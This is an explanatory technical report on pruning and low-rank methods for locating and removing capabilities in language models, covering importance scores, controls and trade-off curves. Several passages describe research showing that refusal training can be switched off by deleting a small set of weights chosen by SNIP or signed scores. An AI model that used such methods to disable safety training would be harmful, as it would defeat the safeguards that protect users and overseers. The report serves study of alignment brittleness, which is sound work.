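# Using pruning and low-rank changes to separate capabilities in neural networks

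## What does it mean to separate capabilities inside a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model is a network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text, and it ends up able to do many things, such as translate, add numbers, write Python, and refuse to help with fraud. Nobody assigns these abilities to particular parts of the network, but training may still place them there. One way to find out is to delete part of the trained network and test which abilities are lost.

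A capability is something a model can do, and researchers measure it by the model's performance on a dataset that exemplifies it. Coding ability, for instance, might be measured by how often the model correctly predicts the next symbol in files from GitHub. Pruning, also called ablation, deletes chosen parts of a trained network by setting them to zero. Two capabilities are separable, rather than entangled, to the extent that a researcher can reduce one before the other declines.

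### The parts of a transformer

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another. Each number in the output is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If a row of the matrix holds the weights 2, 0 and −1 and the inputs are 3, 5 and 4, the output is 2·3 + 0·5 − 1·4 = 2. The second input has no influence on this output because its weight is zero. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero in this way, so the matrix keeps its shape.

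Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write a layer as two additions, leaving aside some rescaling:

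h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the attention block, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward block.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads working in parallel, each with four small matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head draws on, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. The block's output is the sum of the heads' outputs, so removing a head removes one term from the sum, and the rest of the network still runs.

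The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry (replacing negative numbers with zero, say), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite this as a sum too:

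MLP(x) = Σᵤ nᵤ wᵤ, where nᵤ = g(x · vᵤ)

Each u is one neuron. Its incoming weights vᵤ act as a pattern to match against the input, and the function g turns the match into an activation nᵤ. The neuron then adds its outgoing weights wᵤ, scaled by nᵤ, to the stream. Deleting the neuron removes this term. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, use a gated version of the block in which every neuron has a second set of incoming weights.

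To say that a deletion did damage, one needs a measure of error. For language models this is usually the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text:

L = −log p(response | prompt)

If the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a dataset, and the same network has a different loss on each dataset, perhaps low on Python files and high on Finnish verse. The whole method depends on this, because researchers can delete part of the network, compute the loss again on two datasets, and compare the two changes. Many papers instead report accuracy or perplexity (the exponential of the average loss).

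### Choosing what to delete

In this literature, a region is a set of parts said to carry a capability. Most regions are scattered over many layers, and their parts can differ greatly in size.

| Unit | What it is | What deleting it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One number in a matrix | Cuts one link between an input and an output |
| Neuron | One unit of a layer, with its row of incoming and column of outgoing weights | Drops one term from the feed-forward sum |
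| Attention head | One of the parallel units of an attention block | Drops one term from the attention sum |
| Layer | An attention block and a feed-forward block | Passes the residual stream on unchanged |
| Direction | A fixed combination of many entries of a vector | Removes the part of the vector that lies along it |

A typical model with 7 billion weights has vectors with 4,096 entries and attention heads that work with 128 at a time. In such a model, a plain feed-forward neuron has 8,192 weights and a head has about 2.1 million. Larger units leave fewer candidates to test, but if a capability depends on a small part of a head, deleting the whole head will also remove its other functions.

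Directions are on the list because neurons are often poor units of meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and changing their activation affects the model's behaviour on all of them. Barez and colleagues describe how this has pushed researchers towards directions, since models sometimes encode a concept as one combination of many activations. Ferrando and colleagues add a mathematical reason. If two matrices follow each other with nothing in between, one can rotate the vector after the first and undo the rotation in the second without changing the output, so the vector's individual entries are no more meaningful than other directions. The non-linear function inside the feed-forward block acts on each entry separately, which means a rotation there generally can't be undone in this way, and so neurons there are better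 candidates for having their own meaning. The choice of unit can determine what an analysis finds. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a neuron-by-neuron analysis will find little if the network stores its information in directions that span many neurons.

The word "neuron" has different meanings in different papers. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for a value that comes directly out of a non-linear function. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) applies it to any entry of a layer's output vector, and *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) applies it to any row or column of the attention and feed-forward matrices. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues use it for single entries of a matrix, so their finding that about 3% of "neurons" are critical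 for safety refers to 3% of weights. In this report, a single matrix entry is always a weight, even if the original paper calls it a neuron, and a neuron is a unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights.

### From compression to experiment

Pruning began as a way to make networks smaller. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla pruned a network of 2,578 adjustable parameters that recognised handwritten digits. They defined a parameter's saliency as the change in error that deleting it would cause, estimated this for every parameter, and deleted those with the lowest saliency first. With retraining, they could remove about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, and performance stayed almost the same. Deleting the parameters with the smallest magnitudes first increased the error more, and deleting parameters at random increased it too much to plot on the same graph.

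In early work, Le Cun and colleagues charted the saliencies of an older network with 10,000 parameters. They were surprised to find that large groups of parameters were expendable, and they removed an entire layer. The network then misclassified a smaller share of the test digits.

Thirty years later two groups did something similar to the attention heads of transformers. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off heads one at a time in a model that translates English into French. Of the 96 heads in one part of the model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and in half of those cases the translations got better. When they removed many heads together, the translation model could lose about 20% of all its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, an early language model, about 40%. Beyond that, performance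 fell sharply. So a head that can be removed by itself without harm may be needed once other heads are gone, which is a problem for every later study that deletes parts one at a time. Removing half of BERT's heads made it run up to 17.5% faster.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, focused more on what the surviving heads were doing. They first identified heads with recognisable functions in translation models: attending to the neighbouring word, linking a verb to its subject or object, and picking out the rarest word in the sentence. Then they gave each of the 48 heads in the English–Russian model's encoder (the half that processes the source sentence) a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. This closed 38 of the gates and lowered the model's score by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality. The heads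 with recognisable functions were removed last. Because the encoder kept learning as its heads were removed, the result shows that ten heads can be enough after some adjustment, but not that the other 38 had been idle.

Neither group could say whether an important head mattered specifically for one ability, because each pruning run used a single task. Answering that question takes a second dataset and a different aim. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) deleted neurons to remove coding ability from several open models, and described their goal as "separability rather than sparsity per se". Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, go further and use pruning as a causal probe to find out how behaviours are laid out in a model's weights. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) argues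 that pruning for compression and pruning to study capabilities differ too much in purpose to be compared meaningfully. That seems too strong, at least for language models, because Wei and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues both took their scoring formulas from the compression literature.

### The comparison with brain lesions

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. A well-known case is the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for forming memories. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, the strength of such evidence is that it is causal, whereas a brain scan shows only that activity and behaviour are correlated.

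A single case in which a lesion ruins one task and spares another is weak evidence that two functions are separate. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* explains that the first task may simply be harder, so any damage would show up there first. A double dissociation is much less vulnerable to this objection. Damage to region A harms function 1 and spares function 2, while damage to region B does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because a different task suffers in each case.

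The standard example concerns memory. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, recalls testing amnesic patients who could barely form lasting memories but could hold a few items for a few seconds as well as anyone. Other researchers had found patients with the opposite problem, who could repeat back only about two digits but learned new material normally. The damage was in the medial temporal lobe in amnesia and in the left parietal region in the second group. Many psychologists took this double dissociation as proof of separate short-term and long-term stores, but even a clean double dissociation leaves room for dispute about the mechanism behind it. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025), in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, reported nine new patients with poor short-term memory and intact word processing.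 Other psychologists disputed what follows from such cases, and Bormann (2026) defended the inference again in *Both dissociations need to be considered*.

Artificial networks are in some ways better subjects than stroke patients. Researchers can't choose what a stroke damages, and the patient may have had undiagnosed problems beforehand. In a network, they can delete specific weights, compare the result with the intact original, then restore those weights and delete others. Orgad and colleagues, working mainly with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, report a double dissociation between producing harmful answers and refusing to give them.

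But networks may not be divided up in the way the lesion method assumes. In experiments in the 1980s, performance declined gradually as more of the network was damaged, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as graceful degradation. This would be expected if each part contributes a little to many abilities, and in such a network no deletion would remove one ability without affecting others.

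### The basic experiment

Almost every study of separability follows the same four steps.

1. Choose two sets of examples. The target data exemplify the capability under study, and the retain data exemplify everything that should survive.
2. Score the parts. An importance score estimates how much each weight, neuron, head or direction matters to performance on a given dataset, and each part gets one score for the target data and one for the retain data.
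3. Delete some of the parts that matter a great deal for the target data and little for the retain data.
4. Measure both capabilities again, preferably on fresh examples.

Deleting part of a network may sharply reduce the target capability while barely affecting the other, or it may reduce both together. A single deletion rarely shows whether the two are separable, because both survive if almost nothing is deleted and both disappear if everything is. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment, deleting more each time, and plot a trade-off curve with the loss of the retained capability on the horizontal axis and the loss of the target capability on the vertical axis. If the two are fully entangled, the points lie along the diagonal, so a 20% loss of one comes with a 20% loss of the other. If they are separable, the curve climbs steeply at first and bends back towards the diagonal only later.

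Pochinkov and Schoots drew such curves for coding against general text. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, they deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by around 35%. When the drop on general text reached 20%, the drop on code was around 80%. These points are well above the diagonal, but the separation is far from complete.

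A curve above the diagonal can still be misleading, like a single dissociation, because code ability may just be more fragile than ordinary prose ability. One check is to delete the same number of parts at random and see whether code performance still falls first. Another is to swap the datasets and try to remove general text ability while keeping code, as Pochinkov and Schoots also did. If both the original and swapped curves rise above the diagonal, fragility is no longer a good explanation.

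A curve along the diagonal is harder to interpret. The two capabilities may share their parts, the score may have selected the wrong parts, or the units may have been too coarse to separate the capabilities. Failing to separate two capabilities is therefore weaker evidence than succeeding. Even success shows only that the deleted parts are necessary for the capability, not that they produce it by themselves.

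### Why researchers want to know

Some researchers want to understand models, either for the sake of understanding or as a step towards controlling them. Behavioural tests show what a model does only on the inputs tested. If capabilities have their own regions in the network, researchers can also ask which capabilities rely on the same parts, and whether a model's ability to explain why a piece of malware is dangerous can be separated from its ability to write it.

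Others want to remove abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots chose coding as a harmless stand-in for skills that a developer might prefer a public model not to have, such as manipulation. They also mention removing private or copyrighted material. This use is more demanding because the ability has to stay gone when somebody tries to restore it.

Wei and colleagues had a different reason for trying to separate capabilities. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding simple ways around the training. If refusal depends on a few weights that do little else, that would help explain why it breaks so easily. A small, separate region makes a dangerous skill easier to remove, but it also makes a safeguard easier to disable.

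## How does pruning find the weights one capability needs?

The most direct way to find out how much a part matters to a capability is to delete it, run the network on the target data again, and see how far the loss rises. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, turn this into an ablation score for any group of weights, such as all the weights of one neuron:

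score = |average loss after deleting the group − average loss of the intact network|

Deleting a group of weights and measuring the effect requires no theory of what the group does, and the result is exact for a single deletion. But *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) points out that scoring m weights this way takes m + 1 passes over the dataset. At one second per pass, scoring 8 billion weights would take about 250 years. Researchers therefore delete and measure only when there are few parts to test, as with attention heads, and otherwise estimate the effect.

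### Estimating the damage from a gradient

The gradient of a weight is the slope of the loss at the weight's current value. If the gradient is g and the weight moves by a small amount d, the loss changes by about g·d. Training uses the gradient of every weight at every step, and backpropagation computes them all together by working backwards through the network from the loss.

Deleting a weight of value w moves it by −w. Putting −w in place of d gives an estimate of the damage:

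L(weight deleted) − L(intact) ≈ −w·g

If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2 on code, deleting it should raise the code loss by about 0.1, so the weight supports coding. If the gradient is +0.2, deleting the weight should lower the loss by about 0.1, so the weight hurts coding. The SNIP score is the absolute value of this estimate, |w·g|.

Lee and colleagues arrive at the same formula by multiplying each weight by a variable c, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is deleted. They let c vary continuously and calculate how fast the loss changes with c at c = 1, which is w·g. One forward and one backward pass give this value for every weight in the network, instead of the 8 billion passes that direct ablation needs. The formula is older than the name, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) notes.

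SNIP assumes that the loss changes linearly as a weight goes from its current value w to zero. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and the weight is at 1. The slope there is zero, so the SNIP score is zero, yet deleting the weight raises the loss from 0 to 1. Training pushes weights towards flat points like this one, and for that reason the pruning methods of the late 1980s and early 1990s often used the curvature of the loss. SNIP still works in trained networks because a slope that averages to almost zero over all the training text can be steep on Python files or on a single example.

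Wei and colleagues use SNIP to score weights for safety. They take the absolute value of w·g for each example before averaging over the dataset, so slopes with opposite signs don't cancel. A weight with w·g = +0.3 on half the examples and −0.3 on the other half gets a score of 0.3. Averaging first would give it a score of zero.

SNIP also scores each weight as if it were the only one deleted, so it can miss the combined effect of deleting several, a weakness Michel and colleagues showed with attention heads.

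### What the absolute value hides

Lee and colleagues had a good reason to drop the sign, because they were pruning networks before training. At that stage, a steep slope in either direction meant that the connection influenced the loss, and training could use that influence. In a trained network, the sign distinguishes weights that help a capability from weights that hinder it. An unsigned score ranks both kinds highly, but deleting the weights that hinder the capability should strengthen it, which would cancel some of the damage from deleting the weights that help.

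Orgad and colleagues therefore keep the sign for the target data. They average w·g over a set of harmful answers and delete only weights with strongly negative averages, because removing them should make such answers less likely. They also found that deleting the weights with the largest positive averages made models more harmful, as the formula predicts. They used this to switch off refusals, with about 2,600 times fewer deletions than the unsigned method of Wei and colleagues needed. However, applying the signed score directly to examples of refusal did not remove refusal properly.

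For the retain data, they go back to absolute values because they want to protect every weight that strongly influences general ability, and they consider the sign noisier and harder to interpret there. Protecting a weight unnecessarily is also the less serious mistake, since it makes the region only slightly smaller, while deleting a weight wrongly judged harmful from a rough estimate can damage the whole model. In their tests, signed scores for the target and unsigned scores for the retain data gave the best trade-off between the two capabilities.

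They computed their scores from 412 examples from each dataset, which worked better than 128, while larger samples brought no meaningful improvement. They also got much better results from plain text than from text with the markers that separate user and assistant in a chat. They guess that the markers shift the scores towards weights that process the chat format.

### Scoring without gradients

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a score called Wanda, which requires no backward pass:

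score = |w| · ‖x‖

Here x is the input that the weight w multiplies, and ‖x‖ is its norm over the dataset, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values across all tokens. Deleting the weight changes the unit's output at each token by w·x. The squares of these changes add up to w²‖x‖², and the square root of that sum is the Wanda score, |w|‖x‖. The score is therefore the exact size of the change in a unit's output over the dataset when only that weight is deleted.

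Sun and colleagues developed the score because deleting the smallest weights works badly in large language models. In models above about 6 billion parameters, a few entries of the internal vectors are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these entries can matter more than a large weight that multiplies a smaller entry. Deleting half the weights of LLaMA-7B reduced average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2% when Wanda chose the weights, and to 46.9% when they were chosen by size alone. Estimating the norms took only 128 passages of text.

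Wanda doesn't measure how later layers respond to the disturbed output. It treats a bigger disturbance as more important, and it can't tell helpful weights from harmful ones. *Wanda++* (2025) improves on Wanda by combining its score with first-order gradients. Wei and colleagues found in early experiments that SNIP did slightly better than Wanda, and used SNIP for their main comparison between safety and general ability.

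Sun and colleagues rank each weight only against others in the same row of a matrix, which all feed the same output, and delete the same share of every row. This gave consistently better results than ranking across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers. Wei and colleagues adopted this method. In compression, it spreads the damage evenly. But a search for a capability's top 5% of weights will select 5% of every row, including rows that have nothing to do with the capability.

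Compression removes the lowest-scoring weights, but *ConceptPrune* (2024) removes the highest-scoring weights in each row to make an image generator lose a concept. Wei and colleagues do the same for safety, counting only activations from the model's response, not the user's prompt.

### One unit with four weights

This table uses invented numbers to show how much the two scores can differ. In the example, a researcher wants to know which of a unit's four incoming weights matter for code.

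| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Input norm on code | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Input norm on text | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Wanda score on code | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wanda score on text | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of the code loss | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Estimated change in code loss if deleted | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
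| SNIP score on code | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both methods rank weight 2 first. It is small, but its input is very active on code and the code loss is sensitive to it. Wanda ranks weight 1 second, while SNIP ranks weight 4 second. Wanda puts weight 4 last because deleting it would barely change the unit's output, but its gradient of −3.0 means that even a tiny change to it affects the loss. Deleting weight 1 would change the output a lot, but the estimated code loss goes down.

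If the researcher wanted a third weight from SNIP, weights 1 and 3 would tie at 0.2. According to the signed estimate, deleting either would improve coding, so Orgad and colleagues' version would exclude both.

### Scoring neurons by their activity

Pochinkov and Schoots score neurons instead of single weights, using only how active each neuron is. They observed that most neurons stay close to zero on most inputs. They treat zero as a default that carries no information, and assume that a neuron matters more to a dataset the more its activations there differ from zero. They tried four ways of measuring this, and the table applies each to two invented neurons over four tokens, one that fires once and one that is always on.

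| Statistic | How to compute it | Activations 0, 0, 0, 4 | Activations 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of activations above zero | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | Average size, ignoring sign | 1 | 1 |
| Root mean square | Square, average, take the root | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the neuron's own average | 1.73 | 0 |

The four statistics measure importance differently. Frequency ranks the constant neuron higher. Standard deviation gives it zero, which reflects the idea that a neuron with the same value everywhere conveys nothing about the input. Mean absolute value gives the two neurons the same score, but it was the most reliable of the four in practice, and Pochinkov and Schoots used it for most of their results. The choice of statistic mattered little for the feed-forward neurons of OPT-1.3B but substantially for those of Galactica-1.3B,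 another model from Meta. Frequency doesn't work inside the attention heads because no function there turns negative values into zero. In the swapped experiment, with general text as the target, choosing attention neurons by some of the statistics worked worse than choosing them at random.

Activity scores need little compute or memory because they require only a forward pass, and the program can keep running totals instead of storing the activations. Pochinkov and Schoots used 100,000 next-token predictions for each score and ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card. They found that larger samples made the pruning more precise but proportionally slower.

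Activity scores only show correlation. A neuron might fire on every line of Python but contribute almost nothing because its outgoing weights are close to zero. It might also respond to indentation, which is common in code, without helping the model write code. The scores can therefore identify candidate neurons, but testing whether those neurons matter requires deleting them.

### Deleting heads in random groups

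A model has far fewer attention heads than weights (Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads), so it is feasible to delete each head and measure the effect directly. A greedy search deletes each head in turn, keeps the deletion that hurts the capability most, and repeats with that head gone. Finding five heads takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations, each of which may involve generating answers to 100 problems.

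In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) get similar results from far fewer evaluations by deleting many heads together. Suppose a model with four heads scores 80% on arithmetic. It scores 50% without heads A and B, 49% without A and C, 80% without B and D, and 79% without C and D. The score drops by about 30 points only when A is deleted, so A is clearly responsible, even though nobody has tested it alone.

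The full method works the same way.

1. Draw up a list of random groups of heads. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school maths problems, Bair and colleagues used 100 groups with 2% of the heads in each, or about 20. They balanced the groups so that every head appeared about equally often, in this case about twice.
2. Delete one group at a time and record the model's accuracy.
3. Estimate the effect of each head from these accuracies.
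4. Delete the five heads with the most negative estimates and test the model.

The third step is a regression with 1,024 unknowns and only 100 measurements, so countless solutions fit the data. Bair and colleagues choose among them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises non-zero effects. It looks for the values of b and x that minimise

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

M is the number of groups, yᵢ is the accuracy after deleting group i, and b is the accuracy of the intact model. Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j belongs to group i and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the effect of deleting head j. The last term pushes most of the effects to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. If λ is too high, every effect becomes zero and the heads can't be ranked.

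This can only work if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. When both conditions hold, compressed sensing theory predicts that the number of measurements needed grows with k·log(N/k), where k is the number of heads that matter and N is the total, so it grows only slowly as models gain heads. The effects don't add up if two heads can stand in for each other, because deleting both does much more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone.

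In one comparison on the maths problems, removing the heads that the regression found with 100 evaluations lowered accuracy by 48.4 percentage points. Testing every head once took 1,024 evaluations and gave a drop of 47.9 points, and the full greedy search gave a drop of 55.4. Over repeated runs, the regression's average drop was 40.6 points. The lists of heads are less stable than the accuracy drops. With 100 evaluations, the regression's top five contained on average only a third of the top five from testing every head once, and with 300 it contained just over half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads matter most on this task and the others hardly matter, so the methods have little reason to choose the same others. But even for the top two, the agreement with 100 evaluations was only 50%.

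They also compared the regression with ProxySPEX, an existing method that estimates interactions between heads. The damage was about the same, which gives some support for adding up the effects. The test was limited because they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original number of evaluations and let it search only three layers.

Because the regression uses no retain data, a head that every task depends on will rank highly for both maths and code. Bair and colleagues found a few of these "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, and filtered them out. Deleting one of them in Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy by 81 points on maths and 38 points on general benchmarks.

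### Learning which parts to switch off

The switches that Lee and colleagues attached to weights suggest another approach, which is to search for the best setting of all the switches together. They note that this doubles the number of quantities to adjust and makes a hard problem harder, and SNIP avoids the search by measuring one slope per switch. A learned mask carries it out. The researcher lets each switch take any value from 0 to 1 and adjusts the switches by gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure that trains networks, while the weights stay fixed. To remove coding, for example, one could minimise

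L_text − a·L_code + b·(number of parts switched off)

where a and b set the balance between the three aims. The gates that Voita and colleagues put on attention heads were an early relative, although in their case the rest of the network kept learning too.

Because the search adjusts all the switches together, it can find parts that can substitute for each other, which scoring each part separately would miss. But it requires many forward and backward passes, and the result depends on a, b and the starting point. Switches that end at intermediate values, such as 0.4, must then be set to 0 or 1. Because the search can choose from so many combinations, it may also find one that garbles the model's code without switching off the parts the model normally uses to write code.

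| Method | Cost for one dataset | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ablation | One forward pass per part | Parts matter one at a time |
| SNIP | One forward and one backward pass | The loss follows a straight line as the weight goes to zero |
| Wanda | One forward pass | A larger disturbance to a unit's output matters more |
| Activity statistics | One forward pass | Zero is the default, and departures from it carry information |
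| Random groups with Lasso | 100 to 400 evaluations | Few heads matter, and their effects add up |
| Learned mask | Many forward and backward passes | The search finds a good mask, and rounding it does little harm |

### Combining the target and retain scores

A weight that scores high on code may just matter for everything. When Wei and colleagues deleted the 0.01% of weights that scored highest for safety in Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's safety disappeared. But its accuracy on general tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, so the result is weak evidence that those weights matter for safety in particular. A pruning method therefore has to combine the target score with the retain score.

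Pochinkov and Schoots divide one by the other:

score = importance on target data / (importance on retain data + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero and keeps neurons that matter little for both code and text from getting high scores. Without ε, a neuron with an importance of 0.02 on code and 0.001 on text has a ratio of 20, although it does almost nothing on either. With ε = 0.1, its score falls to about 0.2, while a neuron with 3.0 on code and 0.5 on text still scores 5.

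Dividing a weight's Wanda score on code by its score on text cancels the weight and leaves only the ratio of the input norms. For the four weights in the example, the ratios are 1, 6, ⅓ and 1. All weights that multiply the same input therefore have the same ratio, regardless of their size or which output they contribute to. If a weight scores higher on code than on text, it is only because its input is more active on code.

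Wei and colleagues, and later Orgad and colleagues, use set difference instead. They take the top q% of weights for the target data and remove from that set any weight that is also in the top p% for the retain data:

region(p, q) = top q% for target − top p% for retain

In the example, the top two by Wanda score are weights 2 and 1 for code, and weights 3 and 1 for text. Protecting both of these text weights leaves only weight 2 in the coding region. Protecting only the top text weight leaves weights 1 and 2. Protecting the top three leaves none, because weight 2 is third for text. The size of the coding region therefore depends on a threshold that the researcher chooses, even when the network, the data and the scores stay the same.

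The choice of thresholds is just as open in a real model. Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 90% for both thresholds, and their best results came from values around 5%. A statement such as "3% of the weights are critical for safety" therefore holds for one setting of p and q, one score and one pair of datasets. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) recomputes SNIP and Wanda regions at Wei and colleagues' thresholds and at several others, on ten datasets. A trade-off curve also helps, because it shows results at other settings besides the most flattering one.

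### Ruling out other explanations

The simplest control is to delete the same number of parts at random. When Bair and colleagues deleted five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the maths problems fell by 6 points on average, far less than when they deleted the five chosen heads.

Comparison with random deletion is a weak test, because importance scores tend to favour large weights and may favour certain layers, while a random sample consists mostly of small weights from across the model. For a stricter control, Orgad and colleagues sorted the weights in each matrix into 20 bands by size, counted how many of the chosen weights fell into each band, and randomly drew the same number of other weights from that band. The random set therefore matched the chosen weights in number, layer, type of matrix and weight size. Deleting it barely changed the model's harmful answers or general ability.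 They deliberately did not match the rows, because the score may partly detect which neurons the weights belong to.

Almost any informative score would beat even the matched control, because most single weights in a model of this size do very little. Orgad and colleagues therefore also kept the top-ranked weights and deleted about the same number ranked just below them. Deleting this second group damaged the target capability less than deleting the top-ranked weights, but more than deleting a random set, as expected if the ranking is meaningful. The difference between the groups was large in the two Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B it was modest, and deleting the second group did more harm to the model's ability to follow instructions. The ranking seems informative in all three models, but the boundary of the region is much less sharp in Llama.

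The thresholds need their own control, because anyone who tries a hundred combinations of p and q and reports the best will get some apparent separation by luck. Orgad and colleagues used 412 harmful requests to score the weights and another 100 to choose the thresholds. Among the settings that brought a 0-to-1 measure of harmfulness below 0.1, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on trivia questions. If no setting did, they chose the least harmful one that kept accuracy within 10% of the original. They then tested the pruned model on requests from a different dataset. Bair and colleagues were less strict. They chose the size and number of their groups on the same 100 examples they had used to find the heads, and took the final results from the full datasets, which include those examples. Their better evidence comes from a second dataset, where removing heads found on word problems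 also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points.

The value that replaces a deleted part can also affect the result. If a head almost never outputs zero, setting its output to zero gives later layers an unusual input, and the damage is weak evidence of what the head contributed. To check this, Bair and colleagues replaced the output of each of the five maths heads with its average. Accuracy fell by 36 points, compared with 41 when they used zero, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the choice of zero.

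### Deleting in one step or in many

A researcher can compute the scores once and delete the whole region, or delete a little at a time and recompute the scores after each deletion. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly did the second, because other parts of a network sometimes take over from the deleted ones, and scores from the intact network can't show which parts will do this.

Repeated pruning helps less than one might expect. Pochinkov and Schoots report that it gave slightly better results overall, but in OPT-1.3B one-step pruning was slightly ahead early on, by about as much as chance could explain. Later the one-step version behaved oddly, with accuracy on code sometimes improving as they deleted more. For attention heads, the gain from repeating the search depended on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues' greedy search lowered coding accuracy by 20 points, compared with 17 for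 a single round of scoring, and rhyming accuracy by 59 points, compared with 43. The greedy search needed five times as many evaluations.

Pruning in small steps also doesn't guarantee that a model's performance will decline gradually. To remove toxic language from Llama-2-7B, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons at a time. After two steps, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from about 33% to zero. They suspect that the second step deleted a few neurons with very large activations that the whole network relied on.

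The two procedures also measure different things. Scores from the intact network estimate which parts it uses for a capability. Repeated pruning also finds parts that became important only after the first ones were removed, so it comes closer to finding everything that must be removed to eliminate the capability. The region found by repeated pruning will often be larger, and some of its parts may have had little to do with the capability in the original model.

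## How do low-rank methods separate capabilities?

SNIP and Wanda score weights one at a time, which works best if a capability has its own weights. A capability may not, because a network can store information in a combination of a vector's entries, such as 0.8 × entry 1 + 0.6 × entry 2. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs and passes its input on unchanged, so its matrix W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Removing everything along the direction (0.8, 0.6) while leaving the perpendicular direction alone requires changing the rows to (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). All four weights change, and none becomes zero. Deleting weights from W could only remove entry 1 or entry 2 completely, along with whatever else that entry carries.

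The rank of a matrix is its number of independent directions. The change to W in this example has rank one because it only changes the output along (0.8, 0.6), whatever the input is. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-one change can alter all 16.8 million weights, but 8,192 numbers can describe it: 4,096 for the direction it reads from the input and 4,096 for the direction it writes to the output.

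### Splitting a matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The input directions vᵢ are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions uᵢ.

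The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the length of an input along (1, 1) and leaves an input along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Keeping only the piece with singular value 3 gives a matrix with 1.5 in every position, which maps (1, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1). Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that keeping the r pieces with the largest singular values gives the rank-r matrix whose entries have the smallest sum of squared differences from the original's.

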